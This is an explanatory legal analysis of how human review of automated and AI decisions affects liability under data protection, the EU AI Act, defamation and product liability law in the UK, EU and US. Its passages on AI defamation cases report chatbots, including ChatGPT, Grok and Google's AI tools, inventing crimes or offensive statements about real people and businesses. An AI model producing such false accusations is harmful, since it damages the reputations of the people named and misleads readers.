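| Level | Letters with meaningful human involvement | Letters that count as automated |
|---|---|---|
| Full review, with enough time and the customer's file | 10,000 | 0 |
| Nominal review | 0 | 10,000 |
| Retrospective review | 0 | 10,000 |
| Random sample of 500, before posting | 500 | 9,500 |
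| Flagged review of 500, before posting | 500 | 9,500 |
| General review, or none | 0 | 10,000 |

Under this test, flagged review and random sampling have the same legal result, although in the earlier example flagged review caught 42 errors and the sample caught three or four. Retrospective review of every letter might lead the firm to correct 70 mistakes, but under the test it has the same result as no review. A firm that chose its level of review only to satisfy the ICO could easily choose one that helps its customers less.

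In the UK, the firm may be able to comply using less staff time than full review requires. At three minutes a letter, full review takes 500 hours a month. The firm could instead let the system decide, tell customers so and offer a human reconsideration to anyone who asks. If 2% of customers ask and each case takes 15 minutes, reconsideration takes 50 hours a month. It would take 500 hours only if 2,000 customers asked, which is about the number the firm refuses each month. The safeguards also require the firm to explain its decisions and handle challenges, so the difference is smaller than these figures suggest, but probably still large.

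An intermediate option is to automate the approvals and have people decide the 2,000 refusals, which would take 100 hours. This resembles the American health insurance laws that require a clinician only for denials. Some approvals would still fall under the UK rules, because a favourable decision can also be significant there. For example, a customer whose claim is approved for £3,000 instead of £8,000 has a reason to contest the decision. The test is narrower for the police and other law enforcement bodies, whose automated decisions count as significant under the *Data Protection Act 2018* only if the effect on the person is adverse.

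Human review matters more to the firm when a decision uses health data. In the UK, a letter that cancels a customer's health cover because of her medical history is unlawful if the system decides alone, unless one of the stricter conditions applies. That restriction does not apply if a reviewer who meets the criteria checks the decision. There are only 50 such letters a month, so reading them properly takes little time.

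A customer whose wrong refusal got past a conscientious reviewer has no right to human intervention under these articles, because a human has already intervened, though she would have had that right if nobody had read her letter. She can still use her other data protection rights, such as seeing her data and having inaccuracies corrected, and she may have a claim in contract or negligence.

### Uber, Ola and symbolic review

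Courts were already applying a similar test before the ICO wrote its draft. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and argued that staff at an office in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that the human role was much more than symbolic. The drivers also had no chance to give their side before losing their accounts.

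In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain, among other things, how it used drivers' data to produce fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles. The drivers had sued largely to get this kind of information. Later in 2023, another Amsterdam judge held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for not fully complying with the order against it.

The rulings help claimants by putting the burden of proof on the company that says its staff reviewed a decision, since an outsider can't see what happened in Kraków. Our firm would need more than a log of 500 daily clicks on an approve button. Notes on why a case handler agreed or disagreed would help, as would records of the documents she opened and the letters she changed.

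In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a far larger fine of €824,990,000 on Uber. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls it the second-largest fine under European privacy law. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

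The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators.

Even a temporary suspension can be significant, because a driver can't earn money through the app until it ends. A company may have good reason to suspend a driver within seconds if they seem to be stealing from customers. In the EU, it then needs one of the three exceptions, even if a human reviews the case the next day.

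### When a score is the decision

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having its software produce only a score and leaving the final decision to a person. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union restricted this in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not say how it weighted her data. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

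The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

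The court didn't specify how often a lender must follow a score before it relies on the score too strongly, and the question is hard to settle when the score is accurate. Suppose our firm's system recommends an answer to each claim and is right 99% of the time. A careful case handler who catches 70% of the errors would change about seven recommendations in a thousand and agree with 99.3% of them, while a careless one who approves everything would agree with 100%. An agreement rate that high is therefore poor evidence of how much thought the case handler gave each claim. Planting errors and checking whether the case handler catches them would distinguish the two much better.

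Under the ICO's draft, the careful case handler's work would count as meaningful involvement. Her decisions probably wouldn't count as automated in the EU either, because she considers each claim herself and works for the firm that has to explain the decision. A landlord who buys a score from another company and rejects everyone below 600 is more likely to be making automated decisions. UK courts don't have to follow a 2023 judgment of the EU Court, but they may take it into account.

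Once a decision counts as automated, the organisation must give the person meaningful information about the logic involved. Rijo describes a February 2025 judgment in which the EU Court held that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A company that considers its method a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court instead of simply refusing to explain it. Three months later, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide an explanation that met this standard.

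### Recruitment

Automated rejections in recruitment are often easy to overlook because a person makes the final hiring decision. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, an AI ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50 applications and chooses whom to interview. She has made a decision about those 50 people, but nobody has considered the other 950, so their rejections are automated. Reading a random 50 of the rejected applications would help the employer find errors in the ranking, but only the software would have assessed the remaining 900.

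During 2026 the ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions in recruitment, and they agreed to act on its recommendations, according to Guildwise HQ's *Where a small business should stop automating* (2026). The EDPB has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. Employers across the EU can therefore expect regulators to ask what their recruiters actually read.

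An employer could reduce the problem by having the software reject only applicants who fail a fixed requirement, such as holding a legally required licence. On the ICO's reasoning about payment cards, a human would have made that decision in advance. The employer would still have to assess everyone who had the licence, but a recruiter can read 300 applications far more easily than 1,000.

### California's definition

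California's privacy regulator has written its definition of human involvement into binding rules. It finalised them in July 2025, and the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A human reviewer counts only if he or she does three things:

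- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

These requirements closely match the ICO's criteria on training, relevant data and authority. California has no separate rule on timing, but a reviewer who first sees a decision after it has taken effect can hardly have made it. Reviewing only a sample of outputs would fail for the same reason as in the UK, since the business would have used the unread outputs without any human involvement.

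An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, for example by producing a score that the human uses as a key factor. The regulator dropped this from the final rules. A lender that relies heavily on a score may therefore have to treat the score as a decision in Germany, while in California it can avoid the rules if a qualified employee analyses the score alongside other information.

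A Californian business that uses automated decisions must notify people beforehand, give them access to information about how it used the technology and usually let them opt out. In some cases it can offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result instead of an opt-out. The rules apply to decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. The final version dropped insurance, which was in the draft, so the rules probably wouldn't cover most of our firm's letters. Consumers can't sue a business for breaking the rules, because California's privacy law lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

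### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness, mark exams or decide who gets public benefits. For private insurance, the list covers only AI used to assess risk or set prices for life and health policies. Our system for answering claims is therefore probably not high-risk, but our recruitment software could be.

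Article 14 is mainly about design. It requires providers, the Act's term for companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely and remain aware of automation bias. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation" and to stop the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*.

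Even where a person must be able to reverse any output, the Act generally doesn't require them to review each one. A recruiter who monitors totals and checks a sample of decisions might satisfy Article 14 if the risk is low enough, although this seems doubtful for software that rejects people without anyone seeing their applications.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a system scans 50,000 faces and reports 20 matches. At least two people must check each match the police want to act on, but nobody has to check the other 49,980 faces, so this is a strict form of flagged review.

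If each checker wrongly accepts 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 9% get past both. The benefit is much smaller if the same lookalikes fool both checkers, and in the worst case 30% still get through. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the requirement for a second checker in policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers can choose how to organise their own staff to carry out the oversight measures that the provider indicates. The provider's instructions may therefore determine the level of review. If they require a recruiter to confirm every rejection, an employer that checks only a sample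 breaches Article 26, even though the Act itself doesn't require every rejection to be confirmed.

An employer can prove that it appointed a trained overseer more easily than it can prove that she catches errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an employer has named an overseer, trained her and given her a stop button. The Joint Research Centre's participants might well have passed such a checklist, yet they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Experiments are more informative, but a small employer may not have enough decisions or money to run them.

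Complying with the AI Act doesn't settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act leaves the GDPR in force. An employer could appoint an excellent overseer to monitor error rates and still make 950 solely automated rejections. If a recruiter instead reads every application, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to the decisions, but the employer still needs to meet Article 26 of the AI Act because the software influences her.

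The AI Act also gives people who suffer a significant adverse decision a right to an explanation of the AI's role in it. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even if a human reviewed that output carefully and made the final choice.

### When the AI Act's duties start

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

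| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the Act's own list of uses (Annex III) | Recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Those in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I) | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the delay covers the sections of the Act on classifying high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. The right to an explanation depends on that classification, so people probably can't use it before December 2027 either. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

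The amendments also softened a duty that already applied to deployers of any AI system, which was to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Deployers must now take measures to support that literacy, a duty that is easier to meet and harder for a claimant to rely on. The stricter rule about competent overseers will still apply to high-risk systems.

### Fines and compensation

A deployer that breaches Article 26 will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two figures. The GDPR's maximum for breaching Article 22 is higher, at €20 million or 4% of turnover, and the UK's is £17.5 million or 4%. An employer that lets software reject applicants with no real review could in principle face both kinds of fine.

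Fines go to the state, so the French drivers won't receive any of Uber's €825 million. The GDPR separately lets people claim compensation from an organisation whose breach caused them financial loss or other harm, such as distress. The EU Court held in 2023 that claimants must have suffered actual damage, but that it doesn't have to be serious.

Causation may be the hardest part. Suppose our firm's system wrongly refuses a French customer's claim for €2,000, and no exception to Article 22 applies. The firm might argue, as it could in negligence, that a human reviewer would probably have made the same mistake. The customer could reply that the law prohibited the automated refusal itself, so it doesn't matter what a reviewer would have done. Her reply seems stronger where there was no lawful basis for automating the decision than where the firm merely failed to offer her a review afterwards.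 If the refusal was correct, she lost no money the policy entitled her to, so she could claim only for other harm.

The AI Act itself gives individuals no right to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have helped claimants prove causation when a deployer had ignored its duties, but it withdrew the directive in 2025. Claimants will have to use national law. In Germany, for example, someone who breaks a law designed to protect individuals can be liable for the resulting harm. Article 26 of the Act may well be such a law, since the purpose of oversight under Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but no court has had to decide this yet.

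An applicant whom an untrained overseer wrongly rejected in 2028 could then argue that the employer's breach of Article 26 was itself a wrong, without having to prove what a reasonable employer would have done. She would still have to show that a trained overseer would have noticed the mistake. A British company could also be in breach, because the AI Act covers deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside the EU. For decisions that affect only people in Britain, the Act is at most evidence of good practice, and a claimant would have to rely on UK data protection law, contract or negligence.

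## When reviewing an output makes the deployer its publisher

A firm that reviews a decision before it takes effect usually improves its position under data protection law, but the same review can count against it in defamation law. Defamation means damaging someone's reputation through a statement to other people, and libel is its written form. Only a publisher can be liable, but the legal term covers anyone who takes part in communicating the statement, including the reporter who wrote it and the editor who approved it.

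In England a defamation claimant doesn't have to prove that the publisher was careless. Under the Defamation Act 2013, she must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to her reputation, which for a company means serious financial loss. The publisher must then establish a defence, such as truth, so a newspaper that spent weeks checking a false story can still lose. The checking may help with some defences, but it is also evidence that the checker took part in publication.

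Our firm's refusal letters seldom raise this problem, because a letter about a customer's own claim normally goes only to her. But if the system writes that her builder faked an invoice, the firm may have published that accusation to the customer, and the builder could sue.

### The UKJT's test

According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UKJT's final statement treats people as publishers of AI output if they "participated in, or authorised" its publication. They are more likely to count as publishers if they manually reviewed the output before publication, or if they deliberately deployed the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of their business.

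Law firms disagree about how much weight the UKJT gives to manual review. Enyo Law reports that anyone who exercises any manual review before publication "will be liable as an editor", while Mishcon de Reya reports only that review makes a person more likely to be a publisher. Mishcon de Reya's reading fits better with the UKJT's view that the question is "highly fact-specific", since a proofreader who corrects punctuation contributes much less to a libel than an editor who approves the story.

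In its January draft, the UKJT had instead distinguished primary publishers, who create defamatory material, from secondary publishers, who spread material that others created and have more protection under statute. This distinction works well for a newspaper and a newsagent, but AI text may have no human author. The UKJT questioned whether the creator of an autonomous AI could be a primary publisher of what the AI wrote, or was more likely to be a secondary one. It also asked whether the AI's statement was made "by or on behalf of" a person, which claimants often couldn't show, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) explains. It therefore expected most claims over false AI statements to concern careless design, testing or deployment.

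The final test depends on what each company did, so a company can be a publisher of words that none of its staff wrote or read. The test may also apply to companies quite far up the supply chain. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) note in *New tech, old law part 2* that even a developer that only licensed its model might be a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication.

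An older English case gives AI companies a counterargument. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), discussed in Brabners' *3 potential ways generative AI could lead to defamation claims*, the High Court held that Google wasn't liable for a defamatory extract in its search results because the search was automatic and nobody at Google had any input into the words. A company that publishes AI-written articles without reading them could argue the same. However, Google's extract copied words from somebody else's web page, while the AI composes new ones, which the company chooses to present to its readers. As of November 2025, no UK court had given judgment in a defamation claim over AI content, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025).

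### An AI-written news site at each level of review

ARAG's *Can an AI generated statement be defamatory?* cites a 2023 *Guardian* headline about nearly 50 AI-written news sites. Suppose a hypothetical site of this kind publishes 2,000 AI-written articles a month, ten of which would seriously libel somebody. Its editors recognise 70% of the libels they read. For flagged review, software picks out the 200 articles that accuse a named person or business of wrongdoing, including nine of the ten libels. ARAG suggests using AI in a similar way, as an early warning system for editors.

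| Level, before publication | Articles read | Libels published | Published libels that an editor had read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 2,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Flagged review | 200 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Random sample of 5% | 100 | 9.65 | 0.15 |
| General review | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Under full review, an editor approved all three libels, so the site almost certainly participated in publishing them. Under general review, nobody read any of the ten, but the site deployed its AI to publish to the public as a business. Whittaker reports that companies in this position will most likely be liable as commercial publishers. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* also describes liability for "robo-journalism" as seemingly straightforward. The site is therefore probably a publisher of every article, whatever the level of review.

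It is less clear whether spot-checking articles makes a deployer the editor of the ones it didn't read. The answer hardly matters for a news site, but it could matter for our firm, which writes to individual customers, not the public. If case handlers read 500 of 10,000 letters before sending them, and one of the other 9,500 accuses a builder of fraud, the builder can't cite any manual review of that letter.

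The firm has a good argument that it edited only the letters its staff read. The Defamation Act 1996 defines an editor as someone with responsibility for the content of the statement or the decision to publish it, which suggests that the test applies to each statement separately. In *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), a case about internet providers, the High Court also looked for knowing involvement in publishing "the relevant words". The builder could reply that a firm that chooses which letters to hold has also chosen to release the others. That reply is stronger against flagged review than against a random sample, because under flagged review the firm applied its own rule to the letter and let it through. He could also argue that the firm authorised every letter by setting the system up to post them. No English court has settled the point for AI text.

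The builder might also be unable to show that a letter with one reader caused serious harm. The firm might have qualified privilege, a defence for statements made without malice to someone with a legitimate interest in receiving them.

Retrospective review does not count as manual review before publication, but it can still affect liability. English courts have long held that someone who controls a noticeboard or website may become the publisher of a libel by leaving it up after learning of it. A site operator who reviews articles after publication must therefore act on any libel found in the review, or brought to their attention by a complaint.

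Warnings may reduce liability at any level of supervision. Enyo Law explains that a clear notice that text is AI-generated and may contain hallucinations can affect both the text's meaning and whether it causes serious harm. Such a notice helps chatbot companies more than news sites, which need readers to believe their reports. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) points out that someone who can't establish that a company is a publisher may still be able to use data protection law to have false personal data corrected or removed.

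### From Prodigy to Section 230

American courts had to decide whether partial review creates liability long before the text came from AI. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the online service CompuServe carried Rumorville, a newsletter about journalism that an independent company wrote and uploaded before CompuServe could read it. The developers of a competing newsletter sued over Rumorville's statements about them. A federal judge in New York ruled for CompuServe, comparing it to a library or newsstand, which is liable only if it knows or has reason to know about a libel.

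CompuServe's competitor Prodigy advertised itself as a family service. It had content guidelines, software that screened out offensive words and moderators who could delete messages. In 1994 an anonymous user posted messages accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president of fraud. Prodigy argued that it couldn't read the 60,000 messages its users posted each day, but in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) a New York state judge held that it was a publisher because it had chosen to exercise editorial control. On that reasoning, checking some messages made Prodigy responsible even for messages nobody had checked.

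The two rulings encouraged online services not to moderate. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, and the committee report named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision the law would overrule. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider." In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection continues even after the service receives a complaint. A separate provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

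Section 230 doesn't protect a service's own words. It defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A website can select a reader's letter and lightly edit it without losing protection, but ordinary defamation law applies if the website's editor adds the libel.

AI companies can make three main arguments that Section 230 covers their output. The model learned from text that other people wrote, it may be summarising other people's web pages, and the user's prompt determines what it writes about. Elon Musk made a point like the third after the chatbot Grok, built by his company xAI, praised Hitler in public replies on X in July 2025, saying that Grok had been "manipulated" and was "too compliant to user prompts" (Browning, 2026). Courts have also protected search engines that automatically display extracts from other people's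 pages.

The argument against Section 230 protection relies on the law's words "in whole or in part". If a model invents a criminal conviction, nobody else provided that information, and the company that built the model is at least partly responsible for it. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect AI-generated content, and its two original sponsors have taken the same view. The Court has not ruled on the question.

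The case against protection is stronger for invented statements than for accurate quotations. If an AI summary copies a false sentence from a newspaper's website, the newspaper provided the statement, but if the AI attaches an accusation to the wrong person, no outside source made that claim. Our news site would have difficulty claiming protection in either case. It could argue that the AI's developer provided the articles, but the site chose the subjects, wrote the instructions and published the results as its own reporting.

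Even a company that Section 230 protects may now have to defend a lawsuit for longer. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, held that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that the law's main benefit was to end bad cases early. A judge can still dismiss a case under Section 230, but a company that fails to get a dismissal will generally find it harder to appeal before trial.

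### How review affects fault in American law

Where Section 230 does not apply, an American claimant must prove a false and defamatory statement of fact, publication to a third party, fault and damage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*. The need to prove fault is the main difference from England. Because of it, review can help a defendant even if it also helps to show that the defendant was a publisher.

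Private individuals suing for defamation generally have to prove only negligence, so reviewing an output can help the publisher's defense, as it does in other negligence claims. If a news site falsely reported that a shopkeeper had been arrested, it could defend itself by showing that an editor had checked the article against police records and that the mistake was hard to spot. A site that published accusations of crime without any check would have a much weaker defense.

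Public officials and public figures must meet a stricter standard, actual malice, by showing that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that recklessness requires evidence that the defendant actually had serious doubts about the statement's truth, so carelessness is not enough.

An editor who reads an AI article about a senator, doubts it and publishes it anyway has given the senator evidence of actual malice. If the editor notices nothing wrong, the senator will probably lose, and if nobody read the article, it is hard to identify anyone who could have doubted it. The site may know from sampling that its system sometimes invents facts, but that isn't the same as doubting a particular article. The main limit on avoiding liability by not reviewing articles is *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton*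 (1989), in which the Supreme Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice. An email in which a manager cancels the review of political stories because "we'd rather not know" would be strong evidence of deliberate avoidance.

A complaint can give a publisher the knowledge it lacked, although a bare denial doesn't prove that a statement is false. Courts judge fault at the time of publication, and leaving an old article online generally doesn't count as publishing it again. A complaint that arrives a week later is therefore weak evidence of what the publisher knew when it published. A chatbot, however, generates a new answer for each user. If the claimant sends proof that an accusation is false and the chatbot repeats it to someone else a month later, she can argue that the company published it again, knowing it was false.

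### Lawsuits over AI statements

The leading American decision is *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), from a state court in Georgia. Tedone (2026) recounts the facts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. The journalist Frederick Riehl was using ChatGPT to research a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT produced a false summary in which the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. Riehl soon worked out that this was untrue and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

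The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for several independent reasons. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had good reason to doubt the answer, so he could not reasonably have taken it as fact. Walters had not shown negligence, let alone the actual malice he had to prove as a public figure, and he had suffered no damage. Tedone describes these as relatively conventional grounds that leave open questions about publication, reliance and disclaimers.

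The ruling on negligence matters most for supervision. OpenAI had not reviewed the answer, and no company could have staff read every chatbot reply before the user sees it. The judge considered what OpenAI had done across the whole system to reduce errors and warn users, and rejected the argument that releasing a product known to make mistakes was negligent in itself. A news site can rely on this ruling only in part, because it has time to read an article before publishing it and its readers have less reason to expect made-up claims.

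Riehl's check also prevented a second libel. Flascher (2023) warns that people who repeat an AI's false statement face a higher risk of liability in practice than the AI's developer, and that their employer or publisher could be liable as well. Under English law, Riehl could not have defended an article repeating the accusation by proving that ChatGPT had made it.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google has got further than Walters's early arguments about fault might have suggested. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools falsely described him as a sexual abuser, among other things, and that the statements continued after he complained. In July 2026 Google failed to get the case dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision lets the suit continue but doesn't establish that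 Google is liable.

*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) also discusses Starbuck's unusual argument that there was actual malice because output from Google's own chatbot allegedly incriminated the company. This argument seems weak by itself, since a chatbot that can invent a crime could also make false claims about Google's motives. Its answer is therefore poor evidence of what anyone at Google knew. Records of Starbuck's complaints and of how staff responded would be much better evidence.

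Other American suits have produced little case law. Starbuck's earlier claim against Meta ended in a settlement in August 2025. A claim against Microsoft, whose search engine confused an aerospace businessman with a convicted terrorist, went to private arbitration. In Minnesota, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in 2025 over an AI summary that included the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. As a private company, Wolf River may have to prove only negligence, so the court could have to decide how much checking a search company owes the people its summaries describe.

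A German court has been more willing to hold Google responsible. Techdirt reports that in 2026 the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishing companies to scams by confusing them with other businesses. The pages cited in the summaries did not make these claims, and the court treated the claims as Google's own content. The companies had sent Google a warning letter, but Google had not responded adequately. Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

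### Whether the law rewards not looking

If reading an article makes a company its publisher, the company can apparently avoid liability by not reading. That would create a perverse incentive. Suppose the news site were liable only for libels that an editor had read. It would face three claims a month under full review and none under general review, so it would save money by dismissing its editors, even though general review would harm ten people instead of three.

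The UKJT's test largely removes that incentive for a commercial publisher, because deploying AI to publish to the public points to liability whether or not anyone reviews the output first. The site would then face claims over three libels under full review, about four under flagged review and ten under general review. If an editor costs £30 an hour and takes 15 minutes to check an article, flagged review costs £1,500 a month. At an average of £20,000 per libel, it would save the site £126,000 in libel costs compared with general review. Reading the other 1,800 articles would cost £13,500 and save a further £14,000, so it is worthwhile only if nearly everyone the site libels makes a claim.

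Review also gives English publishers access to several common defences, which Whittaker notes won't be available for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed. The public interest defence, for example, requires the defendant to have reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest, and software has no such belief. In 2025 the *Guardian* used this defence, as well as truth, to defeat a libel claim by the actor Noel Clarke. Mondaq's *High Court dismisses high profile libel claim* explains that the court considers the publisher's general approach, including how it investigated the story.

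The publisher needs evidence that it believed publication was in the public interest. Simons Muirhead Burton's *The value of pre publication procedure* recommends writing a memo at the time that records the reasons for this belief. The firm traces the importance of such records to *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2021), in which the judge commented on the editors' lack of a formal policy for demonstrating their belief. Clicking an approval button without adding notes would be weak evidence, and a site that reviews outputs only after publishing them would have no evidence from the time of publication.

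The objection is harder to answer for deployers whose outputs don't go to the public. Suppose ten of our firm's letters each month falsely accuse a builder of fraud. If case handlers read them all and catch 70%, three go out, and the firm is very likely to count as their publisher. If nobody reads them, all ten go out, but it is uncertain whether the firm is their publisher. Ignoring the cost of review and any defences, reading lowers the firm's expected liability only if a court is more than 30% likely to treat the firm as the publisher of an unread letter. If the case handlers caught only 40%, six would go out, and that threshold would rise to 60%.

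A firm with weak reviewers could therefore have a financial reason not to review letters, at least until a court decides whether the firm authorises the letters its system sends. But a case handler who deletes the accusation against the builder before posting the letter has not published it, so the firm can reduce the risk by catching more of these accusations. It could also have software hold every letter that accuses a named person of dishonesty, and remove the accusation unless the refusal depends on it.

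## Liability that supervision does not remove, and how it is shared

Careful review can help a firm defend a negligence claim, but it doesn't release the firm from a promise to pay a customer. Hospitals owe patients duties that they can't pass to a supplier, and manufacturers must compensate people injured by defective products even if they took every reasonable precaution. Review still reduces the number of people harmed, and it can affect how the organisations involved divide the cost.

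### Contractual promises

If our firm is an insurer and refuses a customer's valid £12,000 flood claim, it still owes her the money, however carefully it reviewed the refusal.

The quality of the review may matter more for losses caused by the delay. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an English insurer must pay valid claims within a reasonable time, and the customer can seek damages if it doesn't. An insurer with reasonable grounds for disputing a claim isn't in breach merely because it withholds payment while the dispute continues. A case handler's notes could help show those grounds. A refusal based only on a language model's misreading of an exclusion would be much harder to defend.

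### Duties that an organisation can't delegate

An organisation can usually meet its duty of care by choosing a competent contractor and supervising it sensibly. If the duty is non-delegable, the organisation can hand over the work but, even then, remains liable if the contractor does it carelessly. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, lists a hospital's duty to its patients, an employer's duty to give staff a safe system of work, and duties to road users when work on a highway creates danger.

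The UKJT gives the example of an NHS Trust, which runs hospitals, buying an AI diagnostic tool. The Trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is part of the care it has agreed to provide. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep the patient safe.

Suppose the tool misses 20 cancers a year and the Trust's radiologists catch 14 of them. Their work spares 14 patients from harm and the Trust from 14 possible claims, but it gives the Trust no defence to claims over the other six.

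Liability may still require somebody to be at fault. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), which concerned a school swimming lesson run by a contractor, the Supreme Court described a non-delegable duty that made the council answerable for the contractor's negligence. A Trust could therefore argue that the patient must show that either the hospital or the developer was careless. The UKJT's example does not settle this, because the defect in it is the developer's fault. A patient harmed by an error that no reasonable developer could have prevented might receive no compensation.

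### Defective products in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective software as well as physical goods. It will apply to products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Member states must pass implementing laws by 9 December. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve others had drafts. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

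Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires. A cancer-detection tool that misses some tumours isn't necessarily defective, since no test finds all of them.

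Human review gives the manufacturer little protection once a defect has caused an injury. A third party's act or omission doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a developer owes a patient the same compensation even if a radiologist overlooked the tool's mistake. A warning to check every result can't by itself make a defective product safe. Foreseeable use under the directive includes lapses of concentration by machinery operators. By analogy, a developer that relies on human reviewers should probably expect some automation bias and design for it, though no court has yet applied the directive to this question.

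The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence or breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's requirements on human oversight could count as such rules once they apply. Courts must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence, as Finland's does.

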